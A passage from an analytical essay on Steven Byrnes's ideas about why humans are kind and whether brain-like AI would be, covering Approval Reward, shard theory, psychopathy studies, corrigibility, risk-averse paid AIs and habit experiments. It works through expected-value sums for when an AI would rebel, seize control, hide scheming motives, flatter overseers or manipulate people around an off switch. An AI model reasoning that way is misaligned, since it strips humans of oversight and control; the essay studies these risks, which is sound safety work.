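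Concern for one group can even produce harm that complete indifference would not. Suppose a plan would bring an agent no benefit of its own, help each of 100 members of its group by 1, and harm each of 10,000 outsiders by 1. An agent that cares about nobody scores the plan at 0 and has no reason to carry it out. If the agent counts a benefit to its own group at half weight and harm to outsiders at nothing, the plan is worth

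0.5 × 100 − 0 × 10,000 = 50

and the agent goes ahead. Giving outsiders a weight of only 0.01 would lower the score to −50, and the agent would refuse.

An AI could similarly limit its concern to its developers, one country, or other copies of itself. If it favoured its developers, they might find the problem hard to notice, because they would be testing it on themselves.

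## Why are most people not ruthless if their brains learn from reward?

Byrnes's account of the brain describes people as planners who learn from reward, yet most people won't hurt a stranger for a small profit. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he treats this as a serious question for those who, like him, think alignment is hard, and he finds the usual answers wrong, vague or unsatisfying. If decency comes from a special part of the human reward function, an AI agent without that part would not have it. But a brain-like agent might acquire decency if it comes from ordinary learning or living among equals.

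### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes thinks evolution built some concern for others into the brain's reward function. Sympathy Reward, as he calls it, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about you. For example, a woman talking to her friend Zoe feels good if Zoe seems delighted with her and bad if Zoe seems disgusted with her.

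Byrnes suggests that both rewards come from one circuit, centred on a few cell groups in the hypothalamus. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking would help the circuit recognise a person. The learned predictors that track the woman's own emotions would then react briefly when she thought about someone else's. He inferred this circuit from general principles of neuroscience and the behaviour it would have to explain, so the circuit remains a hypothesis.

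He thinks the circuit works in reverse for enemies, making their suffering pleasant and fighting them attractive. It hardly reacts to people one isn't thinking about. This would help explain how the same man could be devoted to his comrades and take part in a massacre.

Sympathy Reward alone would not make an AI safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes predicts that an agent with only this reward would try to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Wanting others to be happy is still a desire about outcomes. He thinks people don't treat each other this way because Approval Reward also gives them desires about what kind of person to be.

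### How approval could turn into pride

Byrnes claims that Approval Reward responds to imagined audiences as well as real ones, so it can encourage people to be honest even in private. Suppose a cashier gives a woman too much change, and keeping it is worth 3 to her. Getting caught would be worth −5 to her, but the chance of that is only 1%, so the risk lowers the expected value of keeping the money by just 0.05. Then she imagines how Zoe would look at her, and the thought itself brings a reward of −5. Keeping the money is now worth about 3 − 5 = −2, so she hands it back even though Zoe will never hear about it.

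This is different from having learned that theft leads to disapproval. A learned forecast of that kind would fade if she kept getting away with it. With a learning rate of 0.25, ten unnoticed thefts would shrink an expected loss of 5 to

5 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.28

and she would then steal whenever she could gain more than that. If the imagined look produces a real negative reward each time, though, each theft confirms that stealing feels bad. This works only as long as the imagined Zoe continues to trigger the circuit, and Byrnes isn't sure that she would do so indefinitely without some real contact with other people.

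He thinks such rewards occur thousands of times a day and gradually produce pride in being a certain kind of person. He gives his own honesty as an example. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, even if the other person would hardly mind the lie. Yet he readily disagrees with people in public when he thinks he is right, though he knows it will annoy them. He concludes that he is mostly protecting his image of himself as honest. One man's introspection is weak evidence, but it illustrates the difference between wanting approval and wanting to deserve it.

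A programmer could not produce this pride by secretly rewarding a robot each time she noticed it following the rules. Byrnes expects such a robot to want only to be noticed following them, whereas a person's Approval Reward depends partly on what that person is thinking.

People can also feel proud of bad things, because their pride depends on whom they admire. One reader reported that after he replaced his imagined audience with a fictional character he chose, he felt proud of selfish acts that had never made him proud before. An AI with Approval Reward would raise the same problem. Byrnes thinks that if it wanted one particular supervisor's approval, it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because how honest it seems predicts her reaction better than how honest it is.

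### Why ruthless agents seem strange to us

Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why many people find predictions of ruthless AI hard to believe. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she hopes to be a doctor in 15 years has never had any reward from being a doctor. Someone saving for a car gives up pleasures now. Byrnes argues that both people's plans already feel good because they are proud of them and can tell their friends, or imagine telling them.

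People therefore become suspicious of anyone who carries out an unpopular plan purely for its distant results. Byrnes's example is "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate the money. He says most people who hear of it assume the donor really wants the salary and status. A planner without Approval Reward would follow such plans routinely. Among people, only the unusually determined and some psychopaths would resemble it.

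Approval Reward may also explain why people have desires about their own desires, such as wishing they didn't want sweets or wishing they enjoyed homework. According to Byrnes, people mostly want to have the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds. An agent without this reward would normally be content with its desires, because wanting something would mainly lead it to get more of that thing.

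One reader complained that Approval Reward could explain almost any action, including saving for a car, and that it was unclear what it predicted that other theories didn't. This is a fair criticism of the examples, but the theory does clearly predict that an agent trained by reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless programmers coded it in. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and even a faithful copy might fail, because a machine would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human community.

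### Could ordinary rewards be enough?

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a less specialised explanation called shard theory. A shard is a learned value that particular situations activate. When a toddler grabs a carton of juice and drinks it, the sugar gives her a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led her to grab it. Later, the sight of juice makes her plan how to reach it. She could come to value people in the same way. If playing with her brother is fun and gets her hugs and smiles from her parents, thoughts about keeping him happy grow stronger. By adulthood she has many such values, which compete to influence her plans.

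Turner and Pope assume that genes supply only fairly simple rewards, so their theory doesn't require a special circuit for pride or sympathy. It also fits the fact that kindness depends on the situation. A man might ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of him but never donate the price of the suit to save a child abroad. On their account, this is because most of the rewards that shaped his concern came when he could see the person he was helping.

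Shard theory gives more reason for hope about AI. If it is right, developers might get a considerate agent by giving ordinary rewards in the right surroundings and order, without first working out how human social instincts function. Whether the cleaning robots described earlier came to value the button depended on the order in which they noticed things.

But the girl keeps learning, and she may discover one day that pushing her brother over gets her his sweets. If her parents don't see it, she will learn from ordinary rewards to do it again. Turner and Pope could answer that she already cares about him, so she rarely tries it, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. That may protect a value once it is strong, but small children often try pushing and grabbing before then.

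### What psychopathy and early helping suggest

If an ordinary upbringing were enough to produce concern for others, children from the same home should resemble each other in how much they care. Twin studies can test this, because identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the correlation in some trait is 0.66 for identical twins and 0.33 for fraternal twins. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences, is

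2 × (0.66 − 0.33) = 0.66

This accounts for all of the resemblance between the identical twins, so nothing is left for their shared home to explain.

Essi Viding and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2005, when they analysed teachers' ratings of callous-unemotional traits in 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins. These traits, such as a lack of guilt and empathy, are an early warning sign of psychopathy. Genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest, while the shared home accounted for very little.

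This counts against the idea that callous children simply had the wrong upbringing. It doesn't rule out shard theory, because we can't tell from heritability what the genes do. They might weaken a social reward, or they might make a child less fearful in general, so that she learns less from the same scolding. Most of these children also grew up in fairly ordinary homes, and upbringing might matter more if homes differed more.

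An adoption study suggests that learning plays a larger part. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children, most of whom had little contact with their birth mothers. Children whose birth mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, but frequent praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother protected them against this inherited risk.

Experiments on punishment help narrow down what is different in psychopathy. In 1970, Frank Schmauk tested how well psychopathic prisoners and other men learned to avoid errors punished by an electric shock, a verbal rebuke or the loss of money. The psychopathic men learned poorly from shocks and rebukes but well from losing money. Someone with weak Approval Reward should learn poorly from rebukes, though the poor learning from shocks also suggests low fear. The study was small, and prisoners are an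 unusual sample.

Joseph Newman and colleagues (1987) gave prisoners a card game in which the chance of winning fell by ten percentage points every ten cards, from 90% to zero. Since wins and losses were equal in size, a player who kept track would stop about halfway. Psychopathic prisoners played much longer and lost more money. When the game made them wait five seconds after each card, they stopped much sooner. They could evidently learn from losing, but they didn't pay attention to their losses while they were pursuing a reward.

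These results make psychopathy an imperfect model of a ruthless AI, which need not be impulsive. Byrnes attributes the laziness and impulsiveness of many psychopaths to low physiological arousal, which makes them bored and eager for thrills. He attributes their callousness to weak Sympathy and Approval Rewards. Some evolutionary psychologists think psychopathy survives because it benefits psychopaths while they are rare and others are not yet wary of them. Byrnes doubts this, since people in a small band would learn the character of someone they had lived with for years. He thinks it more likely that some children inherit an unlucky, extreme combination of ordinary personality traits.

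Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) tested whether 18-month-olds would help an adult who, for example, dropped a clothes peg and reached for it in vain. Nearly all of the 24 children helped in at least one task of this kind, usually within seconds and before the adult asked. They helped less often if he had thrown the peg down on purpose. In a later experiment, 20-month-olds who were given a toy for helping became less likely to help afterwards, which is hard to explain if they had been helping to get things.

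But children can learn a lot in 18 months. Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) found that encouragement and praise made infants just over a year old help more. Shard theory predicts this, and so does Byrnes's theory, because praise can only teach a child who likes being praised. The two theories differ on why she likes it, and these experiments can't settle that because praise usually comes with hugs and attention.

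The evidence makes it likely that something innate contributes to human kindness and that upbringing affects how it develops. It gives much less support to the circuit that Byrnes proposes.

### Friends who can tell the difference

In 1988, the economist Robert Frank proposed an explanation for why evolution would have favoured kind people over those who only pretended to be kind. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that Frank regards emotions as commitment devices. Guilt can stop people from cheating even when they calculate that cheating would benefit them, and anger can make them punish a cheat even if doing so leaves them worse off.

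Such emotions pay if other people can recognise them. Suppose a partnership is worth 4 to an honest person, 6 to someone who cheats in it, and 1 to anyone who has to work alone. If others recognise a cheat beforehand with probability d, the cheat expects

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 6 = 6 − 5d

This is less than 4 when d is above 0.4. People can sometimes misjudge character, as long as they are right often enough and don't mistake too many honest people for cheats.

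Tooby and Cosmides (1996), two founders of evolutionary psychology, add a reason why friends need to care about each other for their own sake. Banks are least willing to lend to people who badly need money, because those people are the least likely to repay it. Similarly, a hunter who breaks his leg needs help most when he has least to offer, and a partner who only traded favours might abandon him. He therefore benefits from finding friends who value him in particular and would miss him, and from being able to tell them apart from fair-weather friends.

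This doesn't contradict Byrnes's theory, because evolution could have used social rewards to make people trustworthy. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* nevertheless drew a more hopeful conclusion about AI. He argued that the best way to signal devotion to a cult is to become a true believer, and that as men got better at feigning commitment, women would get better at checking for it. If selection for seeming like a good ally made people sincere, he thinks similar selection would probably make AI sincere too, whatever mechanism the brain uses.

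Byrnes replies that the two kinds of selection act on different things. Evolution produced many reward functions and favored those whose owners did well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write one reward function, and training changes what the agent learns from it. The cult member can become sincere only because they already have a mind that can come to believe in the cult. If an AI's reward function gives it no way to become sincere, training might never make it sincere.

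### Could a calculating agent copy any useful kindness?

Byrnes also applies strategy-stealing, his argument about honest and ruthless AIs in training, to human kindness. He compares two very clever people. One ruthlessly pursues having as many grandchildren as possible and cares about nothing else. The other has the usual human drives, such as falling in love. The first can copy whatever the second does that leads to more grandchildren, and stop when it no longer helps, so she should have at least as many grandchildren and probably more.

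Byrnes describes a challenge to his view from evolution. If a ruthless drive to have grandchildren works best, why did people evolve to want love and friendship? He replies that evolution had no way to build such a drive into the brain. This is presumably because "grandchild" is a learned concept that genes can't specify. He also says people are too poor at long-term planning to be effective ruthless strategists. He thinks neither limit would apply to a very capable AI.

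The commenter objected to the first reply by pointing out that some people are psychopaths, so evolution could clearly have made people less caring than it did. This seems right, because evolution could have kept hunger, lust and fear and left out the social rewards, without inventing a drive for grandchildren. Byrnes's case therefore depends more on the second reply.

He has some evidence for it. People who cannot feel pain, because of leprosy or a rare inherited condition, are often careless about injuries even when they know they will suffer for it later. A perfect planner would protect its body without pain. Knowing that something is useful often motivates people much less than wanting it does.

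A small calculation shows how skill could change the result. Suppose that helping others benefits the helper by 2 on nine occasions out of ten and costs her 3 on the tenth. Someone who simply likes helping, and always does it, gains on average

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5

Someone who calculates perfectly helps only when helping benefits her, and gains an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A calculating person who misses or ignores 30% of the good opportunities averages only 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26, which is less than the kind person gets. To do better than the kind person, she has to take more than about 83% of them. If human planning is well below that level and a brain-like agent's is above it, the fact that evolution favored kindness in humans is little evidence about what would succeed for the agent.

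In this account, poor planning explains why social rewards were useful to our ancestors. It explains much less convincingly why people who already have those rewards are kind. A bad planner with no concern for anyone would be clumsy and selfish, like the impulsive prisoners in the card game.

The same reasoning applies to rules of thumb. One reader suggested that an intelligent agent in an uncertain world might learn to do whatever its community approved of, because it could never be sure whose help it would need. For example, a waiter who got a generous tip might save the diner from a mugger that evening. Byrnes agrees that a selfish agent would often follow such a rule, but expects it to learn the exceptions. As a child, he followed the rule of wearing boots whenever it snowed, but now that he understands why boots help, he sometimes leaves them at home.

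A more important limit of the strategy-stealing argument, which Byrnes states himself, is that it assumes nobody can read the agent's mind. A ruthless person can copy every kind act, but in the partnership example people choose partners by their disposition, so she would have to change hers to earn the benefit. The argument is therefore strong when others see only behaviour, but weaker when they can detect motives. Developers may be able to examine an AI's internal activity far more closely than people can examine each other. Byrnes expects that they would then find a scheming agent, retrain it from scratch and get another one, because the reward function would still be of the same kind. If he is right, detecting motives helps only when at least one of the available agents is sincere.

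### Law, reputation and equal power

Perhaps people behave well because bad behaviour seldom benefits them. Societies developed property, contracts and courts by trial and error, and they punish theft and fraud often enough that both are poor strategies for most people. Cheating spreads when it benefits people, as many teachers found once students could get ChatGPT to write their essays. On this view, much of what looks like human kindness is a set of learned strategies for living with others.

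The prediction for AI is encouraging as long as no agent is much stronger than the rest. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might get more of them by working and trading than by stealing, if theft would probably get it switched off, and it could recognize this without human instincts.

In a part of the December 2025 post that grew out of an exchange with Matthew Barnett, Byrnes replies that institutions work because nearly everyone in them already wants to follow norms. Punishing a thief might require a witness, a police officer, a prosecutor, a judge and a jailer, any of whom could take a bribe. If each has a 99% chance of being honest, all five are honest about 95% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, all five are honest only about 3% of the time. Byrnes points to attempts at nation-building, where a good constitution does not by itself make a corrupt society trustworthy. He expects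 AI agents without social rewards, including those whose job is to enforce the rules, to follow rules only as long as it suits them.

He also describes a case without incentives. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter, Beth, in a remote house cut off by a blizzard. Alice could comfort Beth, go and wash the dishes instead, or hurt her out of curiosity, and nobody would know. Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort Beth. The commenter he was answering agreed that Alice would care, but attributed this to parental instinct and doubted that concern for others usually outweighs other incentives. The anonymous experiments described earlier suggest that people also have some concern for strangers, though it is weaker.

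Culture and social rewards probably work together. Rules about property or queuing differ between societies, so genes can't supply them, but a child who enjoys approval will readily adopt whichever rules the people around her admire. Incentives then restrain people who don't care about the rules. Only incentives would restrain a brain-like agent without social rewards, and they would weaken as the agent became harder to catch or switch off. If many such agents came to control most of the world's wealth and weapons, they could agree to take what people owned, and no court could stop them.

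## Can other motives survive in a powerful planner?

Suppose someone finds a way to give a brain-like agent other motives, such as a dislike of lying or a wish to leave people in charge of their own lives. The agent would still have the consequentialist desires it needs for long projects, and these might push the other motives aside as it became more capable. One argument for expecting this is that an agent with conflicting motives would waste opportunities, and a capable agent would learn not to.

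### Do inconsistent agents lose out?

Coherence arguments start from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a diner would pay a cent to swap his onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, and a third to swap mushroom for onion. After three swaps he has his onion pizza back and is three cents poorer, and a patient waiter could continue until he had no money left. An agent avoids such losses if it ranks outcomes consistently and, when it is uncertain, chooses the option with the highest expected utility:

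expected utility = sum of P(outcome) × utility(outcome)

Yudkowsky set out this argument in 2017, and some readers took it to mean that any sufficiently capable AI would pursue some outcome single-mindedly.

An agent can be honest without being inconsistent in this way, even when lying would help it get something it wants. Suppose it wants a project to succeed and could raise the chance of success from 70% to 90% by lying to a client. Refusing can look inconsistent because it gives up 20 percentage points, but that is a waste only if the agent cares about nothing except success. If the agent also has a fixed penalty for lying, like the one in the hidden-fault example, it can maximise its expected utility by telling the truth.

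Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the more general point in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the agent's acts and everything that happened before them. We can give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. By that standard, even a robot that twitches at random is a perfect maximiser. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* therefore concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals.

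*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence pushes agents toward pursuing goals, even if it doesn't compel them to.

This is plausible for agents trained on results. A trading program that kept paying for trades that led back to where it started would earn less than one that didn't, so training would remove the habit. But that pressure comes from the reward rather than from logic, and it would weaken a dislike of lying only where lying brought more reward. The coherence argument therefore adds little to the training argument, and it gives an agent that already values honesty no separate reason to stop valuing it.

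### A planner with two scores

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes uses Shah's point to argue that an agent can be partly consequentialist. He gives the example of a diner who enjoys making the waiter run and so isn't losing money by his own standards, because he is buying cheap entertainment. Byrnes then sketches an AI that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and combines the scores, for example as a weighted average.

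Suppose running a factory under supervision scores 0.6 for paperclips and 0.9 for human control, while seizing every factory on Earth scores 1 and 0. If w is the weight on human control, the AI prefers the supervised factory when

0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.9w > 1 − w

which is true if w is above about 0.31. The AI still plans, invents things and wants paperclips, but it doesn't take over.

The word "remain" is essential because an AI that only wanted people to end up in control could overpower them now and hand control back in a thousand years. Byrnes intends his AI to be corrigible, meaning that it would let people shut it down or change its goals, and would even repair its own off switch. Researchers had tried to get this behaviour from preferences about future states alone, but he suspects that such preferences are fundamentally the wrong kind.

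Byrnes argues that an AI that wants to make paperclips and also wants humans to stay in control wouldn't remove the second desire in order to make more paperclips. That plan would score very badly on human control, so the AI would reject it. He admits that this doesn't cover changes the AI makes by accident, and that an AI that wanted only paperclips would make more of them. People have mixed motives and still invented rocket engines, so mixed motives don't prevent great ability. But an agent with mixed motives could keep them all and still lose to a single-minded rival.

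One commenter pointed out that an AI that wants every press of its off switch to lead to shutdown can satisfy that preference by making sure nobody presses the switch. But people want the machine to stop because they tried to stop it. Byrnes replied that the AI could give a low score to any course of events in which it manipulated people. It would then need a concept of manipulation that still worked in very unfamiliar situations, and he considers learning such concepts a hard, unsolved problem.

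### Why kindness could lead to force

An agent motivated only by sympathy might force happiness on people, even though kindness is the motive many people would choose to add. If a woman refused a drug that would keep her blissful for decades, the agent would count her refusal against giving it to her only because refusing and being overruled would upset her. If the drug also ended that distress within a minute, her refusal would hardly change the total happiness the agent expected.

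In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers balancing sympathy against respect for people's wishes. He expects some intermediate range of sympathy strengths to work, since extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing.

Suppose that forced bliss would raise the woman's happiness by 0.3, and that the agent counts overruling her as a loss of 1. If s is the strength of its sympathy, it forces her when

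0.3s > 1

or when s is above about 3.3. Suppose also that ordinary help costs the agent 0.2 in effort and raises her happiness by 0.1, so that it bothers to help only when s is above 2. With s between 2 and 3.3, it helps her and respects her refusal. But if a new drug doubles the happiness it can force on her to 0.6, the upper limit falls to about 1.7, and no value of s works any longer. A setting that was right when developers chose it could become wrong because of something the agent invented later, unless its respect for refusals ruled out force entirely.

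Byrnes is somewhat hopeful because ordinary people wouldn't force others into a machine that simulates a perfect life. He is less sure how humanity will behave over the very long run.

### Does restraint need the risk of getting caught?

Byrnes wavered for a long time over whether decent motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power. He presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

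The pessimist argues that the desire for approval makes people cooperate when they have similar power and can catch and shame each other. Byrnes stays honest partly because he thinks about getting caught, and that thought comes to mind because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could discover, and then nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it, then alter their brains so that they could admire it even more.

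The optimist replies that the desire for approval also leads people to take pride in their conduct, which doesn't require a real audience. For example, some people try to live up to a cartoon character. They have no reason to seek power over the character's opinion of them, because the character has no opinions.

The pessimist doubts that this pride would last without some real approval and a real chance of exposure, since people do start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed sane and humble. This is weak evidence, because Lee never had absolute power and his government detained political opponents without trial. The experiments on power and corruption described earlier don't settle the matter either.

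Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive great power, but only if developers set them up correctly. He distinguishes these motives sharply from fear, because a ruthless agent that is afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a plan that is almost certain to work.

Greater power also increases what an agent could gain, so even pride that needs no audience might be too weak. If pride works like the fixed penalty for lying, a large enough gain will outweigh it. To keep restraining the agent, pride would have to grow with the size of the betrayal. Something like this may happen in people, since employees in the lost-wallet experiment were more likely to report wallets that held more money. But the sums were small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone would act with vastly more to gain.

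Byrnes would try to build an AI's pride on something it already enjoys. People who love wine tend to admire those who know a lot about it, and may become proud of their own knowledge. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in explaining them honestly. He prefers this to making the AI seek one supervisor's approval, which it might get by flattery. But he admits that the plan seems convoluted and that he is still unsure how the mechanism works in people.

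### Can a patient goal wear down a rule?

When designers forbid a harmful plan, a planner may choose the most similar plan they didn't forbid. Safety researchers call this common problem "nearest unblocked strategy". Byrnes's pessimist expects something like this to happen between an agent's own motives.

Suppose an agent wants everyone to live in drugged bliss but also wants to follow society's norms, which forbid drugging people without their consent. It could encourage doctors to offer the drug to the dying, then to people in severe pain, then to anyone who felt sad. After 50 years, people might think it foolish to refuse the drug and accept laws requiring it. The agent would have reached its goal without breaking a norm that people held at the time.

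The optimist replies that this treats the agent's better motives as stupid and short-sighted. An agent that can plan a 50-year campaign can also recognise it as a campaign, and if it values honesty and respects people's judgment, it can object before taking the first step. Suppose each year's efforts move people 1% further from their original values. Judged one at a time, the steps may seem too small to matter. Over 50 years they add up to

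1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or a shift of about 39%, which an agent that judges whole plans would have to take into account.

This is a good reply, but whether it works depends on what the agent's rule is about. An agent that wants to obey whatever norms people have at the time has no objection to changing those norms. An agent that won't drug people without consent may see nothing wrong with wearing down their resistance until they agree. Such rules protect people only if the agent also objects to manipulating them, or if it cares about the norms they hold now and would endorse on reflection.

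The pessimist adds that the erosion needn't be deliberate. Human culture has drifted a long way as people followed local incentives with little forethought. The optimist answers that nobody was in charge of human culture, whereas a single superintelligence running the world could look ahead. The pessimist replies that this is inconsistent, because the better motives are supposed to be safe by not being about outcomes, yet now they have to make the AI monitor outcomes decades away.

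The optimist thinks an agent can have both kinds of desire without contradiction. It might think of its life as a story in which it cooperates with people today and also helps bring about a good future. The pessimist points out that the two will sometimes conflict, and nothing guarantees which would prevail. The optimist accepts this and claims only that the plan might work.

Byrnes ends up thinking that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, though it could still ruin the plan in practice. That seems right for erosion the agent can predict. Foresight helps less against gradual changes in the agent's values, because those changes would also weaken its ability to check itself, as they would in a language model. One commenter suggested giving the agent a model of where a series of changes to itself would end. The agent could then refuse the first change if the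 last would lead to something like torture, but this requires accurate predictions about a mind that doesn't exist yet.

### Paying a cautious agent

A different restraint, risk aversion, would work even if the agent had no pride or concern for anyone. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026), the philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose training AIs to be risk-averse about resources and paying them to cooperate. Such an AI would prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100. MacAskill and Thornley suggest that this kind of caution is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world.

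They use this utility function as an example, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Having nothing is worth 0, $100 is worth about 0.63, $500 is worth about 0.99, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. A payment of x is then enough when

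0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

which requires about $393. Spread over time, that comes to roughly ten cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of everything it could gain by rebelling.

Too much caution causes a different problem, because the AI may steal to get a small but more certain gain. With the function above, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success. If the first few dollars were almost all it cared about, it would steal the $10.

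An AI of this kind is still ruthless, because it would harm people if that were the safest way to get what it wanted. It cooperates only while it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought acknowledges that an AI that was nearly certain it could win would not cooperate. MacAskill and Thornley hope that earlier, less confident AIs would accept payment to reveal their bad motives and to help make later ones safe.

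A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that such AIs would rebel only when nobody could stop them, so people would lose the warning they might get from a failed rebellion. The reply was that an AI's paid confession, backed by convincing evidence, would give a similar warning without doing any damage.

The proposal also depends on whether training can produce this attitude to risk. MacAskill and Thornley are cautiously optimistic, because many degrees of caution would suffice and choices between gambles are easy to reward accurately. But a brain-like agent would keep learning after training, so the caution would also have to last.

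### When honest advice beats rebellion

Byrnes currently favours building an AI that works out how to protect the world from dangerous AIs and explains the options to people. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks his other ideas are worse. He asked a commenter who supported risk-averse AIs whether such an AI would give honest advice.

Suppose a company asks its AI how to stop a rival's AI from destroying everyone. The company's AI could rebel and deal with the threat itself, or it could give honest advice, which works with probability X. Control is worth 1 to it, a good outcome shared with people is worth 0.99, and catastrophe is worth 0. If a rebellion succeeds half the time, then

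value of rebelling = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50

value of honest advice = X × 0.99 + (1 − X) × 0 = 0.99X

The AI gives honest advice only if X is above 0.50/0.99, or about 0.505.

Risk aversion helps here by making the shared outcome almost as attractive as control. If that outcome were worth only 0.6, X would have to be above 83%. Even if the AI valued the two outcomes equally, X would still have to exceed the chance of a successful rebellion. If that chance rose to 90%, the risk-averse AI would want advice that worked at least 91% of the time, and at 99% no advice would be good enough.

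For honest advice to work, it has to be right, people have to believe it, and they have to carry it out in time. If the chances of these are 90%, 70% and 80%, then X is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504

which is just too low. The condition is plausible when people can test the advice for themselves, as with a repair for a fault in software, or when the AI has a long record of being right. It is also easier to meet when people get a second chance. Two independent attempts that each had a 30% chance of success would give an X of 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

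Byrnes is pessimistic about X in the case that worries him most, which is protecting against dangerous AI. He expects this to require drastic and unpopular measures. People might reject advice to take those measures even if it was correct, and they might not get a second attempt.

The commenter thought people could raise X to nearly 100% by trusting the AI and letting it act without their approval. Byrnes answered that an AI with that much freedom would have no need to rebel, because it could leave. This creates a dilemma, since people may reject good plans if they insist on understanding and approving each one, but they lose control if they approve everything. The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw, but still thought the proposal could work.

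Flattery is a third option. If people pay the AI $500 for advice that sounds good, it can enjoy the money until the catastrophe. If this is worth 0.9 to the AI, honest advice is better for it than flattery only when X is above 91%. Paying for results would remove this temptation in many jobs, but here nobody would be left to withhold the payment if the advice failed. Byrnes points out that a small immediate payment can keep an AI from rebelling only if the AI values it highly, and that this also makes flattery attractive.

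A kind agent could face the same choice between advising people and controlling them. If it cared only that people survived and expected them to ignore its warning, its concern for them would be a reason to take over. Byrnes recognises that his own plan carries this risk, since an AI that cared too much about the future might escape to protect it.

A dislike of overpowering people would change the calculation, as it did in the earlier takeover example. If it lowered the value of rebelling by 0.3, whether or not the rebellion succeeded, honest advice would need only about a 20% chance of working for the agent to choose it. Even if the agent were certain to win, rebelling would be worth only 0.7, so the agent would still choose honest advice that had a 71% chance of working. Byrnes thinks an AI could care about the future without trying to seize control of it, because some people already care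 about it in that way.

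## How much of human behaviour is habit, and how far ahead do people plan?

An agent that weighs rebellion against honest advice has to predict what each would lead to. People can make such predictions, but they also do many things without predicting the results. Byrnes thinks people are too poor at long-term planning to be effective ruthless strategists, and that this helps explain why evolution made them kind instead. Psychologists have studied the limits of human planning by testing whether people's actions depend on the results they expect, and by measuring how many steps ahead people look in puzzles and games.

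### Working for unwanted food

A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or only because pressing has been rewarded many times before. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases until the food loses its appeal. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised a test, called outcome devaluation, that uses this difference to tell the two cases apart.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test. After training a rat to press a lever for food, researchers let it eat its fill of that food or make it feel sick after eating some. They then return it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Because no food arrives, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and can adjust only by using what it already knows about the lever and the food. Rats with moderate training press less,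 but those with much longer training keep pressing, which researchers call a habit.

For years, only one experiment had produced this effect of longer training in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they were sick of, while people with one day of training did not. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training, with 304 participants in total, and failed each time.

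In one of their experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference.

Another experiment closely followed Tricomi's procedure. The one-day group pressed keys about 1,900 times on average and the three-day group about 8,600 times, and then everyone ate as much as they wanted of one snack. In the test, the change in pressing favoured the other snack by 0.66 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.84 in the three-day group. A habit should have made this difference smaller in the three-day group, but if anything it was larger.

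These failures don't show that people have no habits. Someone who has just watched a researcher remove an electrode has an obvious reason to stop and think, and three days of pressing keys is far less practice than years of driving the same road. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success inducing habits with a game-like phone app, where people with longer training adjusted less when a reward lost value. However, the most engaged players were more likely to adjust than the others, even though they had practised more and earned more.

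*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that can reveal inflexible responses after about an hour of training. But the researchers had to exclude 30% to 50% of participants, and they haven't yet tested whether the results match people's habits in daily life.

### A reward that arrives by an unusual route

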